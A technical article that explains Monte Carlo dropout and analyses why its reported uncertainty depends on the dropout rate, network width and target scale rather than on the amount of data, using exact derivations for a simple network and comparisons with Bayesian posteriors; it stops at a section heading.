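# The dropout rate and the size of Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty

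## Monte Carlo dropout and the uncertainty it is meant to measure

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. The user runs a trained network many times on the same input, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and measures how far the answers spread. A wider spread counts as higher uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, introduced the method and argued that the spread approximates the uncertainty that Bayesian statistics would give. Much of the method's appeal is that many networks already use dropout in training, so they don't need to be retrained or redesigned to produce the estimate.

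The size of the spread matters because people use it to make decisions. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the doubtful ones to a person. With a fixed threshold for "doubtful", the system would sort envelopes it can't read if the uncertainty were ten times too small, and would send nearly everything to the staff if it were ten times too large.

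### Units, masks and passes

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. With one hidden layer the calculation is

ŷ = φ(xW₁ + b)W₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers called weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a fixed non-linear function, often one that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU). Each entry of the list φ(xW₁ + b) is a unit. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the outputs lie close to the observed answers, usually by reducing the average squared error. Deeper networks stack more layers of the same kind.

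A large network can fit its training examples too closely, including their noise, and then do badly on new ones. Weight decay counters this by adding a penalty to the error, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. With dropout, the software draws a random mask for each training example, which sets each unit to zero with probability p_d (the dropout rate), and updates the weights with that mask in place. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), explains that the changing masks break up correlations between units. Most software also divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − p_d, so that the average signal stays the same whatever the rate.

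The meaning of p varies in the literature. In Gal and Ghahramani's paper, it is the probability of keeping a unit, but in Gal's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), it is the probability of dropping one.

Ordinary practice turns the masks off once training ends, and the network then gives one answer per input. MC dropout leaves them on:

1. Train the network with dropout at rate p_d.
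2. Give the trained network the input of interest, with dropout still active.
3. Run T forward passes, each with a fresh mask, and record the outputs f₁, …, f_T.
4. Take their mean, f̄ = (1/T) Σ f_t, as the prediction.
5. Take their variance, (1/(T − 1)) Σ (f_t − f̄)², as the uncertainty.

If five passes return 4.1, 3.7, 4.6, 3.9 and 4.2, the prediction is their mean, 4.1, and the variance is 0.115, a standard deviation of about 0.34. The reported variance is this variance across masks, without any added term for noise. *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (Pim and Pryer, 2025) applied the same method to radiotherapy. Pim and Pryer's network predicts the dose that a proton beam deposits at each point of a simulated body, and the passes give a mean and a variance for every point.

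### What the variance ought to measure

Predictive uncertainty combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the example of someone repeatedly measuring a table with a ruler. The readings differ slightly, and the thousandth is as noisy as the first. A little algebra extends the example to epistemic uncertainty.

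Let the table's true length be μ, and let each of n readings y₁, …, yₙ equal μ plus an independent Gaussian error with known variance σ². Bayes' rule combines a prior, which describes what one believed before measuring, with the likelihood, the probability of the readings given a length. The result is the posterior, the distribution of belief after the data. With a flat prior, which treats all lengths as equally plausible at the start, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood alone:

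p(μ | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ exp(−Σ(yᵢ − μ)² / 2σ²) ∝ exp(−n(μ − ȳ)² / 2σ²)

The second step works because Σ(yᵢ − μ)² equals n(μ − ȳ)² plus a remainder that does not involve μ. What is left is a Gaussian centred on the average reading ȳ, with variance σ²/n. This is the epistemic variance. A prediction of the next reading must also allow for the error in that reading, so its variance is σ² + σ²/n. For a ruler with a standard error of 2 mm, in square millimetres:

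| Readings n | Epistemic, σ²/n | Aleatoric, σ² | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 4.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 4 | 4.0004 |

Concentration is the narrowing of a posterior around one answer as data accumulate. Any method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty should show the same narrowing. On this problem, a hundred times as much data should reduce the variance by a factor of 100.

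In classification the outputs are probabilities, and Gal separates the two kinds of uncertainty by checking whether the passes agree. If every pass gives a photograph a 50% chance of showing a dog, the prediction is uncertain but the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If half the passes give 0% and half give 100%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic.

### Epistemic uncertainty relative to what?

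Valdenegro-Toro cautions that averaging the ruler readings reduces the error only under assumptions about how the error behaves. If the ruler's scale is slightly stretched, the average of ten thousand readings will settle on the wrong length, even though σ²/n will be tiny. The formula is correct when errors are independent and centred on zero, but it does not account for faults outside that model.

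The prior also matters. Suppose the carpenter had already estimated the table's length with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The posterior variance is then 1/(n/σ² + 1), which after four readings is 0.5 rather than 1. After a hundred readings it is 0.038 rather than 0.04, so the prior makes little difference. Each variance is exact under its own prior, and "true epistemic uncertainty" has a definite value only once someone has fixed a model and a prior. Valdenegro-Toro writes of neural networks that "There is no ground truth value for model uncertainty".

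For the ruler, and for linear models with Gaussian noise, a formula gives the posterior. A neural network's unknowns are its weights, often millions of them, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all their possible settings that nobody can compute. Researchers who want a standard to check against therefore use a reference posterior, which is the exact or near-exact posterior of a stated model. One source is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a level of Gaussian noise and a covariance function, which sets how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. The posterior for a regression problem can then be computed exactly. The other source is a long sampling run, in which an algorithm moves through the possible weight settings and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The distribution of the collected settings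 approaches the posterior if the run is long enough.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, checked MC dropout against both kinds of reference, a Gaussian process and a sampled network, on small artificial problems. The two references did not fully agree. When the standard deviation of the noise was raised from 0.05 to 0.2, the Gaussian process became markedly less certain where it had data, while the sampled network's variance stayed about the same. In theory the two converge as networks grow very wide, but these were finite models with different priors. So a claim that dropout's variance is "too small" is incomplete without the reference it was compared against.

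### The Bayesian reading of dropout

Gal and Ghahramani claim that training a network with dropout already approximates this Bayesian calculation. They describe the target as the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. In the finite form they use, this process is a network with a Gaussian prior on its weights.

The argument uses variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani choose the family that dropout generates. Each random mask turns a fixed weight matrix M into a random one by setting to zero all the weights that leave a dropped unit. The distribution of these random matrices, q, serves as the approximate posterior. A forward pass with a random mask therefore uses one draw of the weights from q, and T passes use T draws.

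Finding the best q means maximising a quantity known as the variational objective, or ELBO:

(expected log-likelihood of the data under q) − (divergence of q from the prior)

The first term rewards fit. Dropout training estimates it each time it draws a mask and computes the error, because a single random draw gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation. The second term penalises distance from the prior. For a Gaussian prior with variance 1/ℓ² on each weight, this term is approximately (1 − p_d)ℓ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, which is weight decay, plus terms that do not depend on M. A longer length-scale ℓ corresponds to a prior belief in smaller weights and smoother functions, so the penalty is stronger.

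Matching the two objectives term by term gives the weight decay that makes them identical:

λ = (1 − p_d)ℓ² / (2Nτ)

Here N is the number of training examples and τ is the precision of the outcomes, meaning one divided by the noise variance. (The 2 disappears if the software omits the customary factor of one half from the squared error.) Someone who has already settled on λ and ℓ can turn the formula round and read off the noise variance the model implies, 1/τ = 2Nλ / ((1 − p_d)ℓ²). With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.0001, ℓ = 1 and a dropout rate of 0.1, it is about 0.22. The variance of a predicted outcome is then

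1/τ + reported variance

which has the same shape as σ² + σ²/n for the ruler. The first term stands for the aleatoric part and the second for the epistemic part.

The equivalence concerns only the training objective. Training finds the best M for a family of distributions that the user has already fixed by choosing p_d. Even the best member of that family may not be near the posterior, and the family is crude, since each unit's outgoing weights take either their full value or zero. In the thesis, Gal also concedes that variational inference is known to underestimate variance, but does not consider this a great concern in practice. Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout had a better test log-likelihood than two rival Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets they tried. Test log-likelihood measures how much probability a model assigns to outcomes it has not seen. It depends on the mean,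 the noise term and the reported variance together, so a good score does not establish that the reported variance was right.

### Passes, rate and calibration

Running more passes reduces only the sampling error in an uncertainty estimate. The variance of T outputs is itself an estimate, and if the outputs are roughly Gaussian, its typical relative error is √(2/(T − 1)), which is 47% for ten passes, 14% for a hundred, and 4.5% for a thousand. Gal and Ghahramani ran 1,000 passes to draw their plots and found ten enough for a reasonable picture. Gal's derivation shows explicitly that the estimate converges to the variance under the approximate posterior q. If q is twice as wide as the true posterior, even a million passes will not correct the difference.

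The dropout rate directly affects the width of the reported uncertainty. At a rate of zero, every pass is identical and the reported variance is exactly zero, however little data the network has seen. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for crash simulations, describes dependence on this hand-tuned rate as the main criticism of the method, because the variance collapses if the rate is too low and the model degrades if it is too high. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse sensors, also warns that results can be sensitive to both the rate and weight regularisation. Users have little convention to guide their choice of rate. Gal and Ghahramani's paper alone uses rates from 0.005 to 0.5, with the lowest reserved for very small networks.

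Another experiment in the same paper, however, suggests that the choice of rate may matter less once training is complete. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with tanh units (a non-linearity that levels off at both ends) on about 200 atmospheric carbon dioxide readings, using dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The lower rate gave smaller uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two uncertainties were almost indistinguishable. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that both were converging on the uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process. This could happen because training at a different rate yields different weights, and Gal points out that later layers can in principle stretch or squeeze a fixed amount of randomness into any output variance. The experiment shows that the rate alone does not determine the uncertainty, but with one small dataset and two rates only a factor of two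 apart, it is weak evidence that the choice of rate stops mattering after training.

Calibration is a property of the total prediction. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. Gal lists poor calibration among the shortcomings of Monte Carlo dropout. For example, a standard deviation of 5 would be high for a network whose standard deviations on validation examples mostly fall between 0.2 and 2, but low for one whose standard deviations fall between 10 and 15. One way to correct this is to rescale the intervals on held-out data until the stated and actual coverage agree, as Pim and Pryer do.

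Such a repair can leave the epistemic variance badly wrong. In the table example, the correct predictive variance after a hundred readings is 4.04, of which 4 is noise and 0.04 is ignorance. A method that reports 3.64 for noise and 0.4 for ignorance gets the same total, so its intervals are correct, but its epistemic variance is ten times too large. Anyone using that variance to decide whether to take more readings would continue long after they had stopped helping.

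Gal acknowledges in a footnote to his thesis's main derivation that good uncertainty estimates require optimising the dropout rate along with the weights. The derivation works for any rate the user supplies, so it leaves open what makes the reported variance the right size.

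## How the dropout rate sets the variance in the simplest network

The smallest network that can use dropout has no input. It estimates a single number, such as the length of the table in the ruler example, by adding up the outputs of K units, each of which contributes either a fixed weight or nothing. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) solved this network exactly in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*. The posterior for the same problem can also be computed exactly, so one can compare the variance from dropout with the posterior variance.

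### From masks to a variance

One forward pass produces

f = d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + d_K w_K

where w_k is the weight of unit k and d_k is its entry in the mask, which is 1 with probability 1 − p_d and 0 with probability p_d. The network has no offset (or bias term). If it had one, training could store the answer there and set every weight to zero, and the reported variance would be zero at any dropout rate.

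Each d_k has mean 1 − p_d. Since d_k² = d_k, its variance is (1 − p_d) − (1 − p_d)², which simplifies to p_d(1 − p_d). The entries are independent, so their means and variances add:

E[f] = (1 − p_d) Σ w_k

Var[f] = p_d(1 − p_d) Σ w_k²

Var[f] is the reported variance. These formulas hold for any weights, including those of a half-trained network.

Training minimises the squared error, averaged over the n targets y₁, …, yₙ and over the masks. For a given mask, the average over the targets is (f − ȳ)² + s², where ȳ is the mean of the targets and s² is their average squared distance from it. (The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.) The weights can't affect s², so only (f − ȳ)² matters. Its average over the masks is

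E[(f − ȳ)²] = Var[f] + (E[f] − ȳ)²

Training therefore has two aims, to bring the mean output close to ȳ and to keep the variance across masks small.

Verdoja and Kyrki assume that all the weights converge to the same value w. The error formula justifies this. The mean output depends only on the sum of the weights, and for a given sum, Σ w_k² is smallest when the weights are equal. Any inequality would add variance without improving the fit. With equal weights the error becomes

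L(w) = K p_d(1 − p_d)w² + (K(1 − p_d)w − ȳ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

2K p_d(1 − p_d)w + 2K(1 − p_d)(K(1 − p_d)w − ȳ) = 0

and dividing by 2K(1 − p_d) leaves

p_d w + K(1 − p_d)w = ȳ

The trained weight, and the mean and variance that follow from it, are

w = ȳ / (K(1 − p_d) + p_d)

E[f] = K(1 − p_d)ȳ / (K(1 − p_d) + p_d)

Var[f] = K p_d(1 − p_d)ȳ² / (K(1 − p_d) + p_d)²

With 500 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and targets averaging 10, the weight is 0.025 and the mean output is 9.995. The reported variance is 0.050, which is a standard deviation of 0.22.

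This derivation leaves out the usual rescaling by 1/(1 − p_d). *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) gives the mean of each rescaled mask entry as 1 and the variance as p_d/(1 − p_d). With rescaling, training settles on weights 1 − p_d times as large, so the distribution of the outputs does not change.

### What the variance depends on

The mean output falls short of ȳ by p_d ȳ/(K(1 − p_d) + p_d), because minimizing the squared error trades a small loss of fit for less variance. When the targets average 10 and the dropout rate is 0.5, a network with a single unit outputs either 10 or 0, so its mean is 5. With 500 units, the mean is 9.98. Verdoja and Kyrki consider the bias negligible in large networks.

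The variance depends on the dropout rate and the number of units together. When K is large, the formula is close to

Var[f] ≈ (p_d / (1 − p_d)) × ȳ²/K

With 500 units, raising the dropout rate from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by about a hundred. Doubling the number of units halves the variance, because each unit contributes less to the output and the effects of randomly dropping units average out more. Someone who keeps a dropout rate of 0.2 from an earlier project but builds a network four times as wide will get a quarter of the variance, even on the same data.

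The variance also falls with width in a nonlinear network. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) describes a test on a network with 20 inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and 20 outputs. The task was a small regression with 1,000 training pairs, the dropout rate on the hidden layer was 0.1, and each variance came from 3,000 passes. The variance fell roughly as the width to the power −0.7, so doubling the width cut it by about 38%. The paper's theory suggests a power of −1, as in the linear network, which would cut it by 50%. The paper suggests that the two differ because training stopped before the network had fully reached the minimum.

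Neither the number of targets n nor their noise σ appears in the formula. The data enter only through their mean ȳ, so ten readings that average 10 produce the same weights and reported variance as ten thousand that do. More data makes ȳ more accurate, but the reported variance converges to a fixed positive value, while the posterior variance shrinks towards zero.

The variance also grows with ȳ². Suppose a network with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2 estimates a temperature from readings that average 10 degrees Celsius. Its standard deviation is 0.22 degrees. Converting the same readings to kelvins raises their average to 283.15 and the network's standard deviation to 6.3 degrees. The number of readings and their scatter are unchanged, and a degree is the same size on both scales. The conversion changes only the distance from zero, which under a flat prior doesn't affect how precisely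 the readings determine the temperature.

### Earlier versions and weight decay

The argument goes back to Ian Osband's *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), a paper for a workshop on Bayesian deep learning. Its derivation contained an error, which Osband and two co-authors corrected in 2018 in an appendix to a reinforcement learning paper, noting that the overall message stood. Verdoja and Kyrki, who cite only the 2016 paper, made their own correction in 2020 and prepared a workshop version in 2021. The two corrections agree. In the notation used here, the denominator of the weight in the 2018 appendix is 1 + (1 − p_d)(K − 1), which equals K(1 − p_d) + p_d.

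The 2018 calculation also includes weight decay, which Verdoja and Kyrki leave out. This matters because Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation requires weight decay, so a critic of the simple derivation could object that it omits the prior. Adding the penalty λ Σ w_k² to the error gives

L(w) = K p_d(1 − p_d)w² + (K(1 − p_d)w − ȳ)² + λKw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by 2K(1 − p_d), as before, gives

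p_d w + K(1 − p_d)w + λw/(1 − p_d) = ȳ

w = ȳ / (K(1 − p_d) + p_d + λ/(1 − p_d))

The 2018 formula appears to have λ/K in place of λ/(1 − p_d), probably by mistake. (If the error is a sum over the targets instead of an average, the term becomes λ/(n(1 − p_d)), which still does not contain K.) With 500 units, a rate of 0.2 and λ = 100, the corrected term adds 125 to a denominator of about 400, while the printed term adds only 0.2.

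The slip does not affect the conclusion that Osband and the co-authors drew, because weight decay shrinks the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion. For any set of equal weights,

standard deviation / mean = √(p_d / ((1 − p_d)K))

and λ has dropped out. In the example with λ = 100, weight decay reduces the variance by 42%, from 0.050 to 0.029, but it also pulls the prediction down from 10 to 7.6. No setting of λ makes the network confident and correct at the same time.

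The Bayesian choice of λ brings n and σ into the formula, but they have little effect. For a squared error without the factor of one half, Gal and Ghahramani's matching condition is λ = (1 − p_d)ℓ²σ²/n, where 1/ℓ² is the prior variance of each weight. The extra term in the denominator is then ℓ²σ²/n. With ℓ = 1, σ = 10 and 3,200 targets, it adds 0.03 to a denominator of about 400. As n increases, the term shrinks towards zero, the weights grow slightly, and the reported variance rises a little towards its value without weight decay, whereas a posterior variance would fall.

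### A test with 500 units

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula by training the network with 500 units and a dropout rate of either 0.2 or 0.5. They trained each version on two artificial datasets of 3,200 targets, drawn from Gaussians with mean 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 10. Training ran for 600 passes through the data with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each weight. They then estimated each variance from one million forward passes. The last column compares the measured variance with the formula.

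| Dropout rate | Noise s.d. | Weight, theory | Weight, measured | Variance, theory | Variance, measured | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 25% |

The main pattern agrees with the theory. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 should multiply the variance by four, and it multiplied the measured variance by 3.7 on the less noisy data and by 3.3 on the noisier data. Increasing the noise variance a hundredfold would also increase the posterior variance a hundredfold, but it raised the measured variance by only 31% at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 16% at 0.5.

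But the measured variance is too high in every row. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences to sampling noise. If they mean noise from the forward passes, this can't be right, because the typical relative error with a million passes is only 0.14%, and even the smallest excess is about fifty times that. The random draw of the datasets doesn't explain the excess either. For the noisier data, the average of 3,200 targets has a standard error of 0.18. To raise the variance by 52%, the targets would have to average about 12.3 rather than 10, which is about thirteen standard errors too high.

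Unequal weights are a possible explanation. The general formula for the reported variance contains Σ w_k², which equals K times the squared average weight plus K times the variance of the weights between units. So

Var[f] = K p_d(1 − p_d) × (w̄² + variance of the weights)

and any leftover inequality adds to the reported variance, even if the average weight w̄ is exactly right.

Training can also leave the weights somewhat unequal. Raising all the weights together moves the mean output away from ȳ and increases the error steeply, whereas raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount keeps the mean unchanged and increases the error only through the small variance term. With 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, the second derivative of the error is about 2,000 times larger when all the weights change together than when two change in opposite directions. At a rate of 0.5, it is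 about 500 times larger. Plain gradient descent would therefore get the average weight right long before it evened out the individual weights. Adam's adaptive steps change these speeds, so the ratios are only a rough guide to what happened in the experiment.

Noisy targets can also make the weights differ from one another during training. An unusually high target raises the weights of only the units that are on for that example, and the next example has a different mask. If the step size never reaches zero, these random changes never fully disappear, and they are larger when the targets are noisier.

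The table allows a rough check of this idea. To explain the excess variance, the weights would need a standard deviation of about 0.01 when the noise is 1 and about 0.02 when the noise is 10, at both dropout rates. The required spread grows with the noise but hardly depends on the dropout rate, as one would expect if noisy updates were the cause. Verdoja and Kyrki report only one of the 500 weights for each network, so this explanation remains a conjecture. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* offers a similar explanation for its own shortfall. *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (2020) starts from the expectation that the randomness of dropout slows convergence.

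If the conjecture is correct, σ is absent from the formula because the formula describes a fully trained network. In real training, the noise slightly increases the variance. This increase is far too small to track the posterior, and it comes from imperfect optimisation, so it would change with the step size and the length of training.

### Comparison with the exact posterior

Only the sum of the network's weights matters, and this sum is the network's estimate of a single unknown mean. With a flat prior on that mean, the correct posterior variance is therefore σ²/n, as in the ruler example.

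A Gaussian prior on the weights hardly changes the posterior variance. If each of the 500 weights has a prior variance of 1, their sum has a prior variance of 500, and the posterior variance is 1/(n/σ² + 1/500). With 3,200 targets and a noise standard deviation of 10, this is 0.03125, the same as σ²/n to four significant figures. The choice of prior can be important in larger networks.

| Dropout rate | Noise s.d. | Reported variance (formula) | Posterior variance, σ²/n | Ratio |
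|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.0003 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.031 | 6.4 |

At a dropout rate of 0.2, the reported variance is 160 times too large on the quieter data but only 1.6 times too large on the noisier data. The reported variance is the same in both cases and happens to be close to the posterior variance for the noisier data. With the measured variances, the ratios are about 190 and 2.4.

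The error can also be expressed as the number of readings that would justify the reported uncertainty. A posterior variance of 0.050 corresponds to 20 readings when the noise standard deviation is 1, and to 2,000 readings when it is 10. On the quieter data, a network trained on 3,200 readings therefore reports the uncertainty that would be correct after 20.

Dropout can also give too small a variance. If the noise standard deviation were 100, the posterior variance after 3,200 readings would be 3.1, but the formula would still give 0.050 at a rate of 0.2, about sixty times too small. Whether dropout is overconfident or underconfident in this network therefore depends on how the chosen rate compares with the noise, the amount of data, the number of units and the size of the answer.

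### The matching rate

The matching rate is the dropout rate at which the reported variance equals the posterior variance. For a large network, setting the two equal gives

(p_d / (1 − p_d)) × ȳ²/K ≈ σ²/n

and therefore

p_d / (1 − p_d) ≈ Kσ² / (nȳ²)

The left side is the odds of dropping a unit. If the right side is r, the matching dropout rate is r/(1 + r). In the experiment, r is 0.0016 for the quieter data and 0.156 for the noisier data, so the matching rates are about 0.0016 and 0.135. The first is lower than any rate Gal and Ghahramani used in their paper.

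The next table changes one quantity at a time, starting from 3,200 targets, 500 units and a mean of 10.

| Change | Matching rate, noise s.d. 1 | Matching rate, noise s.d. 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | 0.135 |
| n doubles to 6,400 | 0.0008 | 0.072 |
| K doubles to 1,000 | 0.0031 | 0.238 |
| ȳ doubles to 20 | 0.0004 | 0.038 |
| ȳ halves to 5 | 0.0062 | 0.385 |

Each doubling of the data halves the odds, so a rate that was right at one point during data collection soon becomes too high. Doubling the number of units doubles the odds, because a wider network needs more dropout to produce the same spread. If the number of units grows in proportion to the data, the two effects cancel and the matching rate stays constant. The reported variance then shrinks at the correct speed, but only because the network is growing, and it would shrink just as fast if the amount of data stayed the same.

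The posterior variance does not depend on ȳ, but the reported variance grows with its square, so the dropout rate must fall as ȳ grows to keep the two equal. Doubling ȳ divides the odds of dropout by four. A network that has to predict large values for some inputs and small values for others would need a lower rate for the large values than for the small ones.

For some datasets no matching rate exists. In terms of the odds r, the exact variance is Krȳ²/(K + r)², which is largest when r = K, where it equals ȳ²/4 regardless of the number of units. If σ²/n exceeds ȳ²/4, which means ȳ lies within two standard errors of zero, every dropout rate gives too little variance. With 3,200 targets and a noise standard deviation of 10, this happens whenever the targets average between about −0.35 and 0.35. At ȳ = 0 the weights are all zero and so is the dropout variance, even though zero is an ordinary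 value for an unknown mean.

Even where a matching rate exists, it matches only the posterior's variance. At a rate of 0.0016, a pass through 500 units drops fewer than one unit on average, and about 46% of passes drop none. Those passes all return 10.016, the highest value the network can produce, and each dropped unit lowers the output by 0.02. The posterior is a smooth bell curve centred on 10 with the same variance. Using the passes to estimate the probability that the true mean exceeds 10.02 would therefore give zero, while the posterior gives about 13%.

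Finding the matching rate from the formula also requires σ, n and ȳ. Someone who knows σ and n for this problem can calculate σ²/n directly and doesn't need dropout. For a deep network, there is no such direct way to calculate the posterior, and no comparable formula for the matching rate.

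## Why more data does not shrink the variance at a fixed rate

The formula for the simplest network, which has no input and one unknown, does not contain n, the number of targets. Part of this result holds for every architecture. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves, with a short argument, that copying a dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of a dropout network's outputs unchanged.

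### Lemma 1

Osband and colleagues define training as a search for the weights θ that minimise

(average of L(x, y | θ, mask) over the examples and the masks) + R(θ)

L is any loss, such as the squared error, and R is any regulariser, such as weight decay. Their Lemma 1 then follows from four premises:

1. The dropout rate is fixed, so the masks have the same distribution whatever the data.
2. The loss is an average over the examples. If every example appears m times, the sum of the losses is m times as large and so is the number of examples, so the average is the same for every θ.
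3. The regulariser does not depend on the number of examples.
4. Training reaches the minimum.

The original and copied datasets therefore give the same function of θ to minimise, so their minimising weights are the same. With the same weights and the same distribution of masks, the network has the same distribution of outputs at every input. This argument does not require a linear network, a squared error or a particular width.

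A posterior responds differently, because Bayes' rule multiplies in the likelihood once for each example. Consider a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance σ² and an independent prior of variance 1 on each weight. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, give the exact posterior covariance of its weights as

Σ = (ΠᵀΠ/σ² + I)⁻¹

where each row of Π holds the input features of one example and I is the identity matrix. Copying the data m times multiplies ΠᵀΠ by m. Once the data outweigh the prior, the posterior variance therefore falls roughly as 1/m, except in directions that the data don't inform.

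Repeated values can come from separate observations as well as from copying, and a statistician who knew which examples were copies would discount only those. Suppose one person tosses a coin 10 times and sees 5 heads, and another tosses it 1,000 times and sees 500. The second record has the same contents as a hundred copies of the first. Under a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the probability of heads is 0.14 after 10 tosses and 0.016 after 1,000. A dropout network that meets the four premises gives the same distribution in both cases. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but conclude from it that an agent relying on dropout can't distinguish a set of data observed once from the same set observed many times.

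### The weight-decay objection

The third premise is false for dropout as Gal and Ghahramani derived it. Their matching condition for λ has the number of examples N in the denominator. The log-likelihood is a sum that grows with N, while the prior enters only once, so dividing the whole objective by N to get an average loss leaves a factor of 1/N on the penalty. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) likewise divide the divergence from the prior by N in *Concrete Dropout*. Training on ten copies of a dataset therefore cuts the penalty to a tenth, which moves the minimum, so Lemma 1 no longer applies. A defender of the method could say that the lemma applies only when users forget to adjust their weight decay.

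The one-layer network shows what the adjustment does. With the Bayesian penalty, the trained weight is

w = ȳ / (K(1 − p_d) + p_d + ℓ²σ²/n)

and the reported variance rises with n, as the last term shrinks. This happens at every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, for every prior variance and every noise level, provided that the targets keep the same non-zero mean. The training does depend on n, but the dependence has the wrong sign.

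Suppose there are 500 units, the dropout rate is 0.2, the targets average 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If each weight has a prior variance of 1/500, then ℓ² = 500 and the sum of the weights has a prior variance of 1. The exact posterior variance of that sum is 1/(n + 1).

| Targets n | Added term, 500/n | Mean, dropout | Mean, posterior | Reported variance | Posterior variance |
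|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.44 | 5.00 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50 | 8.88 | 9.09 | 0.039 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 5 | 9.87 | 9.90 | 0.049 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.050 | 0.0010 |
| 3,200 | 0.16 | 9.99 | 10.00 | 0.050 | 0.0003 |

As the number of targets grows from 10 to 3,200, the reported variance rises by about a quarter while the posterior variance falls by a factor of 291. The two are equal at about 21 targets. The reported variance is too small by a factor of 2.3 with 10 targets and too large by a factor of 160 with 3,200.

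The two columns of means are close throughout. Weight decay affects the prediction roughly as a prior should, pulling it towards zero when there are few targets and pulling it less as the number of targets grows. The spread grows with the prediction because the same weights determine both.

Many users keep λ fixed as their dataset grows. Lemma 1 then applies in full, and the Bayesian reading also implies a noise variance proportional to Nλ/ℓ². The settings that gave 0.22 for 1,000 examples give 2.2 for 10,000. Someone who adds this term to the reported variance, as the derivation requires, would get a wider prediction from ten times as much data. To keep the noise estimate steady at a fixed λ, they would have to increase ℓ with the size of the dataset, and the prior would no longer be a belief held before seeing the data.

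### Why smaller weights are no remedy

Gal and colleagues accept that a fixed rate is a problem and explain why. At a given rate, larger weights produce a larger output variance, so lowering the variance means shrinking the weights. Eliminating it would mean setting them to zero, which would prevent the network from fitting the data. Training therefore balances reducing the variance against fitting the data. They call this a "degeneracy" in how the model represents uncertainty when the rate is fixed.

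In the linear network, shrinking the weights enough to match the posterior standard deviation would greatly increase the training error. With 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, the dropout standard deviation is 2.2% of the mean for any set of equal weights. The posterior standard deviation after 3,200 targets is 0.018. To match it, the weights would have to fall from 0.025 to 0.002, and the network would then predict 0.79 instead of 10. This would remove 0.05 of variance from the training error but add about 85 through the worse fit.

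Le Folgoc and colleagues find the same problem by analysing the masks. They treat each mask entry as an unknown with a prior probability of 1 − p_d of being on. Bayesian inference would use the data to update this prior, but MC dropout keeps drawing masks from it, and training finds only a single best value for each weight that the masks multiply. All the randomness in the outputs therefore comes from a distribution that the data never change. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) similarly attributes the problem to the fixed dropout rate together with the fixed variances of the approximate posterior's components.

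Training can also reduce the variance by storing part of the answer in a bias. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small nonlinear network on noisy targets that averaged 0.5 at every input. When the last layer had a bias, training put the 0.5 into the bias and set the weights to zero, and the reported variance fell to zero. The variance is no better as a measure of knowledge in this case, since a bias can bring it to zero after a single reading, when a posterior would still be wide.

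A constant in the last layer can't represent a function that changes with the input, so most networks have to keep some nonzero weights. Later layers can still reduce the randomness from earlier ones, as Gal points out in his thesis, and training can spread a signal over more units so that the effects of dropping them average out. Lemma 1 covers these possibilities too, because any weights that minimise the training objective for one copy of the data also minimise it for a thousand copies.

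### Why noise in the targets drops out

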